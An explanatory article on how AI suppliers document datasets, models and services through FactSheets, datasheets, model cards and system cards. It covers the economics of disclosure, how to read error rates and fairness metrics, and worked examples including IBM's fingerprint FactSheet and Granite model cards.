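# Supplier documentation of AI models: factsheets, model cards and system cards

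## What supplier documentation is and where it came from

Supplier documentation is an organisation's published account of an AI system it has built or sells. It describes what the system is for, what data went into it, how the organisation tested it and where it fails. The organisation writing it usually also wants people to use the system. Researchers proposed several of the main formats within a few months of each other in 2018, taking the ideas from older industries such as electronics, food and consumer goods.

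A supplier builds or releases a model, or sells a service based on one. A deployer puts that model or service to use, and a user works with the result. When a bank buys a credit-scoring service from a software company, the company is the supplier, the bank is the deployer and the loan officer who reads the scores is a user. The loan applicant has none of these roles, although the score may matter most to them. One organisation can be both supplier and deployer, as when a hospital trains a model for its own wards.

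Supplier documentation may describe a dataset, a model or a service. A dataset is a collection of examples, such as voice recordings with their transcripts. A trained model is a program whose internal numbers an algorithm has adjusted until its outputs fit such examples. A service is what the customer uses, usually over the internet, and it may contain many models. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), IBM's proposal for documenting whole AI services, gives the example of a service that translates speech into speech in another language. It contains a speech recogniser, a translation model, a speech synthesiser and perhaps a model that detects tone. Good test results for the recogniser do not establish the error rate of the translated speech. The paper also points out that a system made of safe components can be unsafe, and that it may be possible to build a safe system from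 unsafe components. A deployer therefore has to know whether a document covers a dataset, a model or a whole service before relying on any number in it.

### What the seller knows and the buyer does not

Part of the case for these documents goes back to an argument about used cars. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof (1970) analyzed markets where sellers can judge quality and buyers cannot. Someone who has owned a car for a while knows whether it is good or a lemon, but a buyer can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them, and most of the cars left for sale are lemons.

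Akerlof's numerical example shows how far this can go. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. Lowering the price doesn't help, because owners of the better remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price *p* up to 2, the average quality on offer is *p*/2 and its value to a buyer is three quarters of *p*, so no car sells at any price. If buyers and sellers had the same information, even just the same rough guess about each car, trade would go ahead.

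Arnold and colleagues cite this argument in favour of FactSheets. They write that many businesses lack the expertise to evaluate the AI services on the market and do not know what a service is intended for, how well it performs or how fairly it treats different groups. They argue that a readable standard document would narrow this gap and give an advantage to suppliers who earn their customers' trust. They offer no measurements of how businesses choose AI services, so the argument remains an analogy, and an imperfect one. A deployer can often try a service on its own data before committing, provided it has suitable data and people who know how to run the test. The supplier's knowledge is also less complete than the car owner's, because the supplier may never have seen the kind of cases the deployer will feed in.

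Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains and licences as remedies. A guarantee moves the risk of a bad product onto the seller. A brand name lets a disappointed buyer retaliate by not buying from that firm again. The list does not include descriptions written by the seller, presumably because the seller of a bad product can write one too. Such a description is most useful when a false one would harm the seller.

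### The borrowed practices

The FactSheet takes its form from the supplier's declaration of conformity, a supplier's own written assurance that a product meets stated requirements. According to *The Use of Supplier's Declaration of Conformity*, from the US standards agency NIST, a manufacturer may base the declaration on confidence in its quality control or on tests that it runs or commissions. The manufacturer chooses the laboratory, which need not be accredited. This saves time and money, particularly for exporters who would otherwise have to use designated laboratories abroad. However, under ISO's (2004) international standard for these declarations, citing other parties' assessments does not reduce the supplier's responsibility in any way.

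The American National Standards Institute's guide, *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, suggests that a supplier's own declaration of compliance may be appropriate where the risks of non-compliance are generally low, penalties deter violations, injured parties have efficient recourse and the industry has a history of compliance. NIST likewise warns against the method where it would compromise health, safety or the environment. Yet American law has manufacturers certify their own motor vehicles, which are not a low-risk product. Each vehicle carries a permanent label certifying that it meets published federal safety standards. A foreign manufacturer must also submit to the American courts and name an agent in the country to receive legal papers.

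In 2018, Arnold and colleagues found that AI services had no standard choice of error measure, no standard way of estimating it and no standard test of how a model copes with dataset shift, meaning a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. They worried that suppliers free to choose their own metrics and test conditions might choose flattering ones, and they wanted precise, codified tests that customers could reproduce. Until such tests exist, a FactSheet has the form of a declaration of conformity, but most of the requirements a product could conform to are missing. A deployer can learn from it what the supplier measured, but must decide whether the results are good enough.

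The rules for children's products are stricter. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in its *Third Party Testing Guidance*, federal law requires testing by an outside laboratory that the commission has accepted, and it has accepted more than 600 of them worldwide. The manufacturer must have the product retested after any material change that could affect compliance, and periodically while production continues. CPSC explains that the manufacturer or importer still writes the certificate, but bases it on the outside laboratory's results. For general-use products that fall under a safety rule, who signs the certificate is largely the same. The main difference is that CPSC accepts the manufacturer's own tests.

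Arnold and colleagues said that for some products, such as children's toys, a supplier's declaration is not enough. They thought outside certification of AI might come eventually, but probably only for the highest stakes, for regulated business processes and for the public sector. They wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first so that suppliers and customers could work out together what the documents should contain, and suppliers could keep some freedom to innovate. They warned that compulsory outside checks against immature requirements could needlessly stifle a young industry. They also cited an argument against self-regulation, which holds that industry's participation is welcome but should not stand in the way of legislation.

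Another model for AI documentation was the electronics datasheet. Every capacitor or resistor comes with one, which gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for the data that go into AI. A small flaw in a component may look harmless when the part is tested alone but cause serious trouble in the finished circuit, and they argue that biases in a dataset spread through an AI system in a similar way. Electronics datasheets complement international standards for making and testing components, but data had no equivalent.

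The nutrition label, which a 1990 law made compulsory in the United States, is the best-studied of these precedents. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) collects the evidence on its effects. In one survey, more than 80% of consumers said they looked at the label when deciding what to buy or eat. In another, five years after the mandate, about a third said they had stopped buying some food because of what they read there. Consumers were less sure how to interpret the "Daily Value" percentages, which compare a food with a recommended intake. These figures are encouraging for labels in general, but they are self-reported and concern a short, compulsory label in a fixed format, whereas none of the AI proposals of 2018 began with a legal mandate.

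### From datasheets to system cards

The first proposals dealt with data. Gebru and colleagues posted theirs, for datasheets, in March 2018. A datasheet is a set of written answers to questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its creators collected and cleaned it, what people should use it for, and who distributes and maintains it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, puts the number of questions at over fifty. They include who paid for the dataset, whether it is a representative sample of something larger, and whether the people in it consented. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, because they hoped that creators would reconsider their choices as they wrote. They also say that a datasheet is not meant as proof of what a dataset contains, a limit that applies to much of the documentation that came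 later.

The dataset nutrition label followed in May 2018 and relied more on computation. Holland and colleagues had surveyed people who work with data and found that 74% of respondents knew of no explicit best practices in their organisation for analysing a dataset before building a model on it. Their prototype has seven modules, of which only basic metadata is compulsory. Others show simple statistics, plots of one variable against another, or correlations with an outside reference such as census data. They tried it on Dollars for Docs, a dataset from the news organisation ProPublica, and limited their work to tables of fewer than 10,000 rows. A reader who has the data can recompute such statistics, but a written answer about motives or consent is harder to check. Some modules, though, are meant to stand in for data that the owner will not release, so the reader has to trust the supplier.

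Bender and Friedman (2018) addressed language data in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*. A data statement records which varieties of a language the data contain and who the speakers were. Someone planning to use a system can then compare those speakers with the people it will serve.

In August 2018 the IBM researchers first posted the FactSheet proposal, which focused on the finished service rather than the data. In October, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages for each trained model, with test results for separate groups of people. The team presented the paper in January 2019 at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in Atlanta. Timnit Gebru co-wrote both this paper and the datasheet paper, and the model card team intended the two documents to complement each other.

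System cards came later, and the first ones covered specific systems rather than general-purpose models. In February 2022 Meta published a pilot card for the system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that model cards had seemed insufficient because the same image classifier may help to remove harmful posts in one product and to recommend posts in another. The accompanying paper by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022), *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, describes the card as an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how they use data. OpenAI used the name for its image generators. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* acknowledges both model cards and system cards as inspiration and covers safeguards both inside and outside the model. The format is still in use, for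 instance in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). For general-purpose models it has grown into a longer report on capabilities, risks, safeguards and the decision to release.

The earlier formats have lasted too. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations each for model cards and datasheets, and notes that Hugging Face, a platform where people share models, has adopted model cards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that every training dataset have a datasheet before an organisation admits it to its registry. The citations show that researchers know the formats, but not whether suppliers fill them in well. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) that the published documents varied so much in breadth and depth that models were hard to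 compare.

### How to read a test result

A model learns from examples called training data. Its developers hold back other examples, called test data, to measure the finished model, because a model can do well on examples it has seen without having learned anything that applies to new ones. Even when the two sets are kept separate, the test gives only an estimate of the model's errors, since nobody can observe them on every case the model will be used on. The estimate is most trustworthy for cases that resemble the test data.

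Many models answer a yes-or-no question by producing a score. A fraud detector, for example, might give each card payment a number between 0 and 1. The decision threshold is the score above which the output counts as a positive, here a suspected fraud. In an invented example, a supplier tests its detector on 1,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
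| Flagged | 80 true positives | 40 false positives | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 860 true negatives | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are true cases, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of true cases that the model catches, here 80 of the 100 frauds, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 120, or about 67%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector gets right, here 940 of 1,000 payments, or 94%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate.

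Suppose the supplier raises the threshold, and the detector then flags only 70 payments, 60 of them fraudulent. Precision rises to about 86% and sensitivity drops to 60%, though the model has not changed. A supplier that advertises only precision could present this as an improvement, but a bank that cares most about missed frauds would disagree. Mitchell and colleagues therefore include decision thresholds among the items for a model card. Precision also depends on prevalence, and tends to fall where true cases are rarer than they were in the test.

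Errors often can't be counted this way for a model that writes text or draws pictures, because there is no single correct answer, so its suppliers need other measures. The filters around it may still be yes-or-no models. For example, OpenAI's list of safeguards for DALL·E 3 includes classifiers that check users' prompts. Such a classifier can let a harmful prompt through or block a harmless one.

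## The FactSheet: documenting a whole AI service

A software developer who builds on an AI service sends it inputs over the internet and gets outputs back, but can't access the models and datasets inside it. This lack of access is the main reason Arnold and colleagues wanted a document about the whole service. They add that data scientists mostly build such services while software developers mostly use them, so a developer may not be able to tell what a technical document about one model means for the whole service.

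A reader also can't judge a service simply by combining the documents for its parts. Suppose a speech translation service passes each sentence through three models, and each model handles 95% of sentences correctly. The service gets 95% of sentences right if all three models fail on the same ones, but only 85% if they fail on different ones. Each model's document would show 95% in both cases, so somebody has to test the assembled service. Even the strongest AI systems seldom depend on one model alone, according to IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models*.

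### The five groups of questions

The proposed questions cover purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage. A supplier may answer "N/A" where a question does not apply and "Proprietary" where it wants to keep something from competitors. Even then, Arnold and colleagues expect some disclosure. They suggest, for example, that a company selling fraud detection for health insurance claims could withhold its exact algorithm but should name the general type and supply sample outputs with explanations.

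The purpose questions start with the supplier's identity and include "What is the intended use of the service output?" The supplier also states where customers have used the service before and whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect. Human review affects how to read every error rate later in the FactSheet, because a reviewer may catch a wrong flag on an insurance claim, while nobody checks output that goes straight to a door lock.

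Under basic performance, the supplier names its test datasets, describes its method, justifies its metrics and reports the results, including how fast the service responds. It also states whether any third party has tested the service and how an outsider could check the figures.

The safety group of questions covers unintended harm. One question is "What is the expected performance on unseen data or data with different distributions?" Arnold and colleagues treat both dataset shift and unfairness as a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it ideally should have learned from. The ideal for dataset shift is the data the model will be used on, while the ideal for fairness may be data from a more equitable world. A lending model could therefore fit its real applicants closely and still be unfair, because it learned from prejudiced decisions. Arnold and colleagues want some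 measure of risk to be roughly equal across groups such as races or genders, but they concede that definitions of fairness can contradict each other and that no fixed threshold suits every context. For explainability, they favour models that people can read directly, because a reader may spot a rule that reflects a quirk of the training data.

Security covers deliberate harm. An attacker may change an input slightly so that the model gives a wrong output, corrupt the training data, or extract information about that data by sending many queries. The supplier answers "How could this service be attacked or abused?" and lists unsuitable uses and any procedures that prevent them. Lineage covers the data and settings behind each version, the dates of retraining, and which version was running on a given day. An auditor would need this record after something went wrong.

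### A fictitious fingerprint service

The appendix to Arnold and colleagues' paper contains two completed FactSheets for fictional services. In one, Raj Kumar Biometrics Services offers a service that checks whether a fingerprint image matches a given identity. A lock manufacturer wants to build it into doors for call centres. A worker types a seven-digit number and touches a sensor, and the door opens if the service returns a match.

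The supplier reports, for several decision thresholds, how often the service refuses the right person. The last column below applies those rates to a hypothetical call centre where 1,000 employees each try to open the door once.

| Threshold | Wrong people accepted | Right people refused | Employees refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both errors equally common | 3.7% | 3.7% | 37 |
| Stricter | at most 1% | 6.0% | 60 |
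| Stricter still | at most 0.1% | not given | unknown |
| Strictest | none in the test | 12.4% | 124 |

A buyer can see the trade-off for greater security here, but can't tell which row applies to the service, because the service returns only a yes or a no and the supplier doesn't state the threshold it uses. The supplier also lists the 0.1% setting as one of its metrics but gives no result for it, although a lock manufacturer might well want that setting.

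The figures come from FVC2002, a public fingerprint dataset that the supplier also lists among its training data. The supplier mentions a held-out set but doesn't say whether it kept the test prints out of training. If it didn't, the error rates are probably too low. Elsewhere the supplier claims to have tested the service only on call centre employees. Under fairness, it describes a test on its own staff and other office workers in the building. It gives no figures for either group.

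The office workers included men and women of various ages and skin tones, and the supplier noticed no systematic differences. In other answers, it admits that the service works less well for children and people with a history of manual labour, and extremely poorly with other types of sensor. People without fingerprints can't use it at all, and people it wrongly refuses have no means of redress. A call centre might find this acceptable. A building contractor would learn that the service is a bad fit for its workers, but not how poorly it would perform for them.

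The supplier answers "Proprietary" to questions about how it trained the models, when it last updated them and how it monitors them for drift. It makes spot checks at customers' sites every quarter but keeps the trend in the results confidential. Its most useful answer may be that any third party can call the service just as a customer can. Since the test data are public, the lock manufacturer could rerun the test and then try the service on its own workers.

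The second example, a service called DataTrendly that forecasts trending topics on social media, is harder to check. People who aren't customers can examine only the forecasts it releases each year for that year's most popular trends. Its accuracy on those may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the obscure topics a customer wants to follow.

### Versions and components

Under the paper's version rule, a supplier can add test results to a FactSheet but can't remove any. Each change to the service requires a new FactSheet, and the old ones stay as they were. This makes it harder to drop an embarrassing result once it is on record, and lets a customer compare the service's behaviour in use with the figures from development.

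The rule does not oblige a supplier to record a bad result, so a supplier could run ten tests privately and enter only the best one. Arnold and colleagues hoped that software would fill in most of the FactSheet during development, in a form that auditors could check. This would help if the supplier couldn't switch the recording off. The rule also fits poorly with services that change constantly. DataTrendly builds a new model for each customer query, and its answer to "When were the models last updated?" is "N/A".

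If some components come from other organisations, the FactSheet for the whole service has to include information from them. Ideally, each supplier writes a FactSheet for its component, and the company that assembles the service attaches these to its own and adds what is missing. Customers may demand more openness from the assembler than anyone has demanded from its suppliers. Arnold and colleagues expect the assembler to pass these demands on to its suppliers, as retailers do. This takes some bargaining power, which a start-up that builds on a much larger company's model may not have.

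They also suggest that FactSheets could form the basis of service-level agreements, the contracts that set out the performance a customer is entitled to. A supplier would then have a financial reason to get its figures right.

### From voluntary document to certification

Arnold and colleagues thought FactSheets might start as voluntary and then, before any outside certification, become a requirement in practice through peer pressure, like the Energy Star label for efficient appliances. Their evidence for the peer pressure is a field experiment on openness in local governments, which, unlike AI suppliers, don't compete for customers.

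The paper mentions the objection that self-regulation should not delay legislation in one sentence and does not answer it. The objection matters most if the voluntary stage is slow, because buyers go without documents in the meantime. Hind, Houde and colleagues wrote in *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (2019) that they did not yet know of any developers who had adopted FactSheets, model cards or datasheets for regular use. The European Union has since made some documentation compulsory.

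### IBM's method for writing FactSheets

Hind and colleagues also had nine developers at IBM write FactSheets for their own models, starting from a sample with 39 questions. Six of them later tried a version with ten questions and still found it difficult and slow. Some had forgotten how they had transformed their training data. In one case, reconstructing this took several hours over two days, although the table had only 1,000 rows and the data scientist responsible was still available. Most developers assumed that bias was not an issue for their model and declared the question not applicable, even where further questioning showed that bias might be an issue. A buyer who finds "N/A" under fairness should therefore consider that the developer may not have checked for bias.

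The next year, Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020) proposed a seven-step procedure in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*. A small team interviews the people who will read the FactSheet, then the people who know the facts, and uses what it learns to write a template of questions. The team tries to fill in the template itself, then has the people who know the facts do so. Readers then point out what is missing, superfluous or confusing. Finally, the team repeats the process for another audience. Half an hour with one person in each role is enough to begin.

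The resulting documents differ widely. In a regulated industry a FactSheet may exceed a hundred pages, while a start-up's may contain little more than a purpose, inputs and outputs. Richards and colleagues write that "one size does not fit all". Buyers therefore lose a common basis for comparison, although many participants in the earlier study had wanted to compare FactSheets. The team had used the method for nearly two dozen models but did not compare the results with FactSheets written without it. Two years later, *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (2022) still described the usefulness of such FactSheets as something earlier work had posited.

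One of the team's FactSheets covers a real model, the Object Detector in IBM's open-source catalogue, which draws boxes around objects in photographs and labels them. The FactSheet reports several weaknesses. The stability of the model's output fell to 50% even at the mildest of five levels of added noise or blur. The testers also found the model weak against deliberately altered images. They only had time to try a one-step attack, and they expected stronger attacks to do more damage. They did not test for dataset shift.

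That omission would matter in a hypothetical case from Richards and colleagues, in which a city sorts residents' photos of graffiti and broken glass to send out repair crews. They point out that if damage is harder to detect on crowded streets, affluent areas with less crowding might get more repairs. The city's ethics board would need a FactSheet with different questions, about the whole service.

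IBM published the method and a collection of examples on a website called AI FactSheets 360, which it announced in *Accelerating the Path Towards AI Transparency*. Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* reproduces IBM's example for an audio classifier, whose results show that a supplier could make a model look much better by choosing which metric to report. The classifier has an area under the curve of 0.968, which means that it ranks a clip containing a given sound above a clip without it about 97% of the time. Its mean average precision, also on a scale from 0 to 1, is only 0.357. Both figures can be correct because having mostly rare sounds lowers precision but not the area under the curve.

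### From FactSheets to Granite

In December 2020, IBM announced plans to sell automated FactSheet tools as part of its data science software (Dobrin, 2020). IBM's *AI Factsheets* describes the resulting product, which records a model's purpose, measurements and history. For models in use, the record also includes results on quality, fairness and drift. Users can export the record as a report. Since version 5.3.0, IBM has supported the product only within watsonx.governance, its wider system for overseeing AI.

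The product partly provides the automation hoped for in the 2018 paper, but for different readers. IBM names validators and approvers as readers, who check models before and during use. An outside buyer sees the record only if the company that keeps it shares it.

IBM publishes model cards for its own Granite language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The card for *granite-4.1-3b*, a small model released in April 2026, gives the intended use as AI assistants "across diverse domains, including business applications", which rules out very little. It then lists about thirty benchmark scores for this model and two larger ones. The largest model does worse than the middle one on some benchmarks, so IBM did not simply drop awkward results. The card has no results for separate groups of people and no test of dataset shift. Its single-paragraph limitations section warns of inaccurate,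 biased or unsafe responses and leaves safety testing for particular tasks to developers.

The card lists twelve supported languages, including Czech, but none of its three multilingual benchmarks covers Czech. Scores for the other languages appear only in averages. IBM gave more detail in its 2025 answers to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores suppliers on what they disclose. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM estimates that 80% of its training documents other than code were in English and 0.28% in Czech, so a Czech buyer has good reason to run its own test.

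Information on lineage exists but is scattered. IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* gives the size of the training data as about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The hosting company FriendliAI's copy of the card for the newer Granite 4.2 8B refers readers to one site for the list of datasets and another for details of the initial training. IBM also offers a compressed version of that model, which stores numbers less precisely to save memory. Its page, *Granite Quantized Models*, refers readers to the original model's card. Under the 2018 rule, the compressed version would have needed its own FactSheet, because compression can change a model's answers.

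IBM's *Granite 4.2* promises "cryptographic signatures, ISO certification, and full transparency disclosures". The signatures let a customer confirm that a file comes from IBM and that nobody has altered it. The certification concerns how IBM manages AI. According to IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, outside auditors examined its training, testing and data governance practices for Granite 4.0, but examining those practices does not confirm the benchmark scores. As for the disclosures, the AI Accountability Lab, which tracks the training-data summaries required by EU law, could not find one for Granite 4.2 or for three earlier Granite releases. Its list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, describes this analysis as preliminary.

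IBM offers something like the guarantee that Akerlof lists as a remedy. It protects customers of its watsonx platform against intellectual property claims over the models IBM developed, with no cap on its liability. The Granite 4.1 card contains no comparable promise about accuracy.

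## The model card: reporting results group by group

Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card mainly to show how a model's errors differ between groups of people, which an overall result can hide.

| | Patients with the disease | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 450 | 18 | 4% |
| Group B | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Both | 500 | 33 | 6.6% |

The overall rate is close to group A's because nine tenths of the cases are in group A. A clinic that serves only group B should expect to miss about 30% of its cases, not the overall 6.6%.

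Disaggregated evaluation means reporting results separately for each group or condition, as well as overall. Other industries learned to do this from their mistakes. Car makers used no crash-test dummies with typical female proportions until researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring drug trial results by age, race and gender. Suppliers still write model cards for single classifiers, as OpenAI did in 2026 for one that detects abuse images.

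### Model details and intended use

The first of the card's nine sections, model details, lists who developed the model and when, its version and type, and where to send questions. A deployer needs these details to determine whether the card describes the model it has and whether a known bug affects that version. The developer's name may also reveal a conflict of interest.

The intended use section lets a deployer rule out a model before studying any figures. In it, the supplier names the intended uses and users, and the uses it considers out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues took this idea partly from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is a warning not to use a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens. But suppliers may define intended use as broadly as they like, as IBM did in its Granite card.

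### Factors: groups, instruments and environments

A factor is anything that might make the model work better or worse. Mitchell and colleagues divide factors into groups of people, instruments such as cameras and microphones, and environments. Face detectors, for instance, are often less accurate in poor light or humid air. Factors can combine. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that poor light hampers face detection more for people with darker skin. A supplier that tests only in good light will therefore miss some of the gap between groups.

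The supplier lists the factors that could foreseeably affect the model's performance and the factors it has results for, and explains any difference. For example, the supplier of a face detector may know that skin type matters but have no test photographs with skin type labels. A deployer can then run its own tests on the factors that lack results.

Suppliers choose the groups for their own cards. Barocas and colleagues see some advantages in this, because a development team knows how its system works and can test it before release. Outsiders can often only send inputs and observe outputs, but they may notice a disparity that the team overlooked, and readers may find them more credible. Outsiders produced most of the well-known evaluations that compare results by group. In one, Gender Shades, researchers tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. Women with darker skin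 made up only 7.4% of one existing dataset and 4.4% of another, so the researchers built their own from portraits of members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

Someone also has to decide who belongs to which group. Race and gender are social categories, and official records may not match how people describe themselves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using labels that people chose for themselves, or else labels clearly marked as other people's perceptions. Barocas and colleagues warn that guessing from appearance can be inaccurate, and they question whether anyone should impose such labels at all. Some people may not want the evaluation to happen, because a dataset that records group membership can do harm. If many labels are wrong, each group also contains members of the other, so the measured gap between them will usually be smaller than the real one.

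### Metrics: four error rates

In the metrics section, the supplier names its performance measures, explains why it chose them, and gives its decision thresholds and its method for estimating uncertainty. For models that sort cases into positive and negative, Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing four error rates. The table shows these rates for the invented fraud detector from earlier, at its original threshold.

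| Error rate | Meaning | Fraud detector |
|---|---|---:|
| False positive rate | Share of honest payments that it flags | 40 of 900 (4.4%) |
| False negative rate | Share of frauds that it misses | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| False discovery rate | Share of its flags that are wrong | 40 of 120 (33%) |
| False omission rate | Share of unflagged payments that are frauds | 20 of 880 (2.3%) |

The false negative rate is 100% minus sensitivity, and the false discovery rate is 100% minus precision. An honest customer wants a low false positive rate, while an investigator who must check the flags wants a low false discovery rate. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask suppliers to state which rates they prioritised and why. They would also like digital cards to have a slider showing how the rates change with the threshold.

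Several definitions of fairness require some of these rates to be equal across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced two such definitions in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. For a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay, with repayment as the positive outcome, equality of opportunity requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a positive prediction in every group, so the false negative rates must be equal. Equality of odds adds the same requirement for applicants who would default, so the false positive rates must be equal too.

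Equal false negative rates correspond to equal opportunity only when a positive result is something people want. A positive from a fraud detector flags someone as a suspected fraudster, so equal false negative rates mean only that fraudsters in each group are equally likely to go undetected. Comparing false positive rates shows whether honest customers in some groups are wrongly flagged more often than those in others.

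An imperfect model can't equalise all these rates if prevalence differs between groups. Chouldechova (2017) shows why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Suppose a group has *N* members and prevalence *p*. The model catches *Np* × (1 − false negative rate) true cases. Each correct flag comes with, on average, false discovery rate ÷ (1 − false discovery rate) wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the *N*(1 − *p*) members who are not true cases gives:

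false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × false discovery rate/(1 − false discovery rate) × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same false discovery and false negative rates but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ.

Chouldechova used this result to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose that in each group, 40% of high-risk ratings were wrong and the score missed 30% of reoffenders. The formula then gives false positive rates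 of 49% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants.

A supplier that reports only one rate can therefore pick the one on which its model looks fair. Even equal rates can be a bad sign. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), researchers deliberately made the risk scores of black defendants less accurate. The false positive rates became equal when those scores were barely better than random, so the black defendants selected for detention were chosen largely by chance rather than for their risk.

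### Evaluation data and training data

A deployer uses the evaluation data section to decide how far the results apply to its own cases. Mitchell and colleagues want suppliers to include public datasets, so that others can repeat the tests, and difficult cases. For a model meant for one workplace, they suggest one test set that resembles the staff and another that includes children, older people and others from outside the workplace.

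The training data section should ideally be just as detailed, and it helps a deployer guess where the model is weak. If the data are confidential, Mitchell and colleagues still ask for a basic breakdown by group.

### Quantitative analyses: intervals and intersections

The quantitative analyses section gives the results for each factor alone and then for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible. The intervals matter because dividing a test set into groups leaves fewer cases in each. In the disease example, group B's 15 misses in 50 cases give a 95% Wilson interval of about 19% to 44%. This interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that possible true rate. Group A's interval runs from 2.5% to 6.2%. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the model might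 miss anywhere from about one in five group B patients to more than two in five.

The choice of confidence interval also matters for very small groups. If a model missed none of five cases, the Wald interval, the simplest textbook method, would give a miss rate of 0% to 0%, implying no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would give 0% to 43%. In simulations for *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), Wald intervals contained the true value less often than they should.

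Intersectional results cover people who share two or more characteristics, such as older women. The idea comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who discussed a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors by Emma DeGraffenreid, a Black woman. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people, so it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people were male factory workers.

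Error rates reported separately by gender and by age can hide differences between groups defined by both. Suppose a test set has 100 true cases in each of four groups, and the model misses 2 young men, 18 older men, 18 young women and 2 older women. The miss rate is 10% for men, women, young people and older people alike, so a card with results by gender and by age would show no gap. Gender Shades did find gaps by gender alone and by skin type alone, but all three systems it tested had higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or for people with darker skin overall.

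Each added factor splits the results into more and smaller groups. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) reports how well a model predicted patients' deaths in 30 groups, each a combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The groups ranged from 9 to 817 patients, and the median group had five deaths. Sensitivity ranged from 33% to 100%, partly because some groups were so small. But among groups with at least 100 patients, the breakdown also revealed substantial differences that the results for single characteristics had hidden.

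Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. With 30 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, one or two will probably look significant even if the model works equally well for everyone. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which for 30 comparisons would divide the significance threshold by 30. This makes real gaps in small groups harder to confirm. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, puts a confidence interval on every result and displays the groups that rank highest on both the size of the gap and the evidence for it.

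Even a clearly real gap may have little to do with the group itself. Barocas and colleagues give an example from a NIST evaluation of face recognition, which found that systems more often failed to match two photographs of the same person if that person was Asian. The report noted that this might be because the time between photographs differed from group to group.

A model may also be less accurate for one group because that group has more hard cases. Suppose a model is right on 95% of clear cases and 70% of borderline cases in every group. If 80% of group A's cases are clear, the model is 90% accurate for that group. If only 40% of group B's cases are clear, it is 80% accurate for group B. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will generally perform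 unequally when groups differ in such ways. They recommend adding a weighted comparison that gives the overall population the same mix of cases as the group in question, which would remove the gap in this example.

However, a weighted comparison could also make a bad model look acceptable. A better model might get 90% of the borderline cases right, and group B would gain most from it. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't always distinguish poor fit from differences in the data. They also warn that if the test data are unrepresentative, both kinds of comparison may be invalid without assumptions about how people came to be in the data. A card would have to state those assumptions for readers to judge them.

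### Ethical considerations and caveats

In the ethical considerations section, the supplier describes any sensitive data the model uses, the possible harms and its own efforts to reduce them. The supplier also states whether the model could inform decisions about matters such as health or safety. A deployer can use this information to decide whether it needs extra safeguards or an outside review. The caveats and recommendations section covers remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data, and helps a deployer plan further tests.

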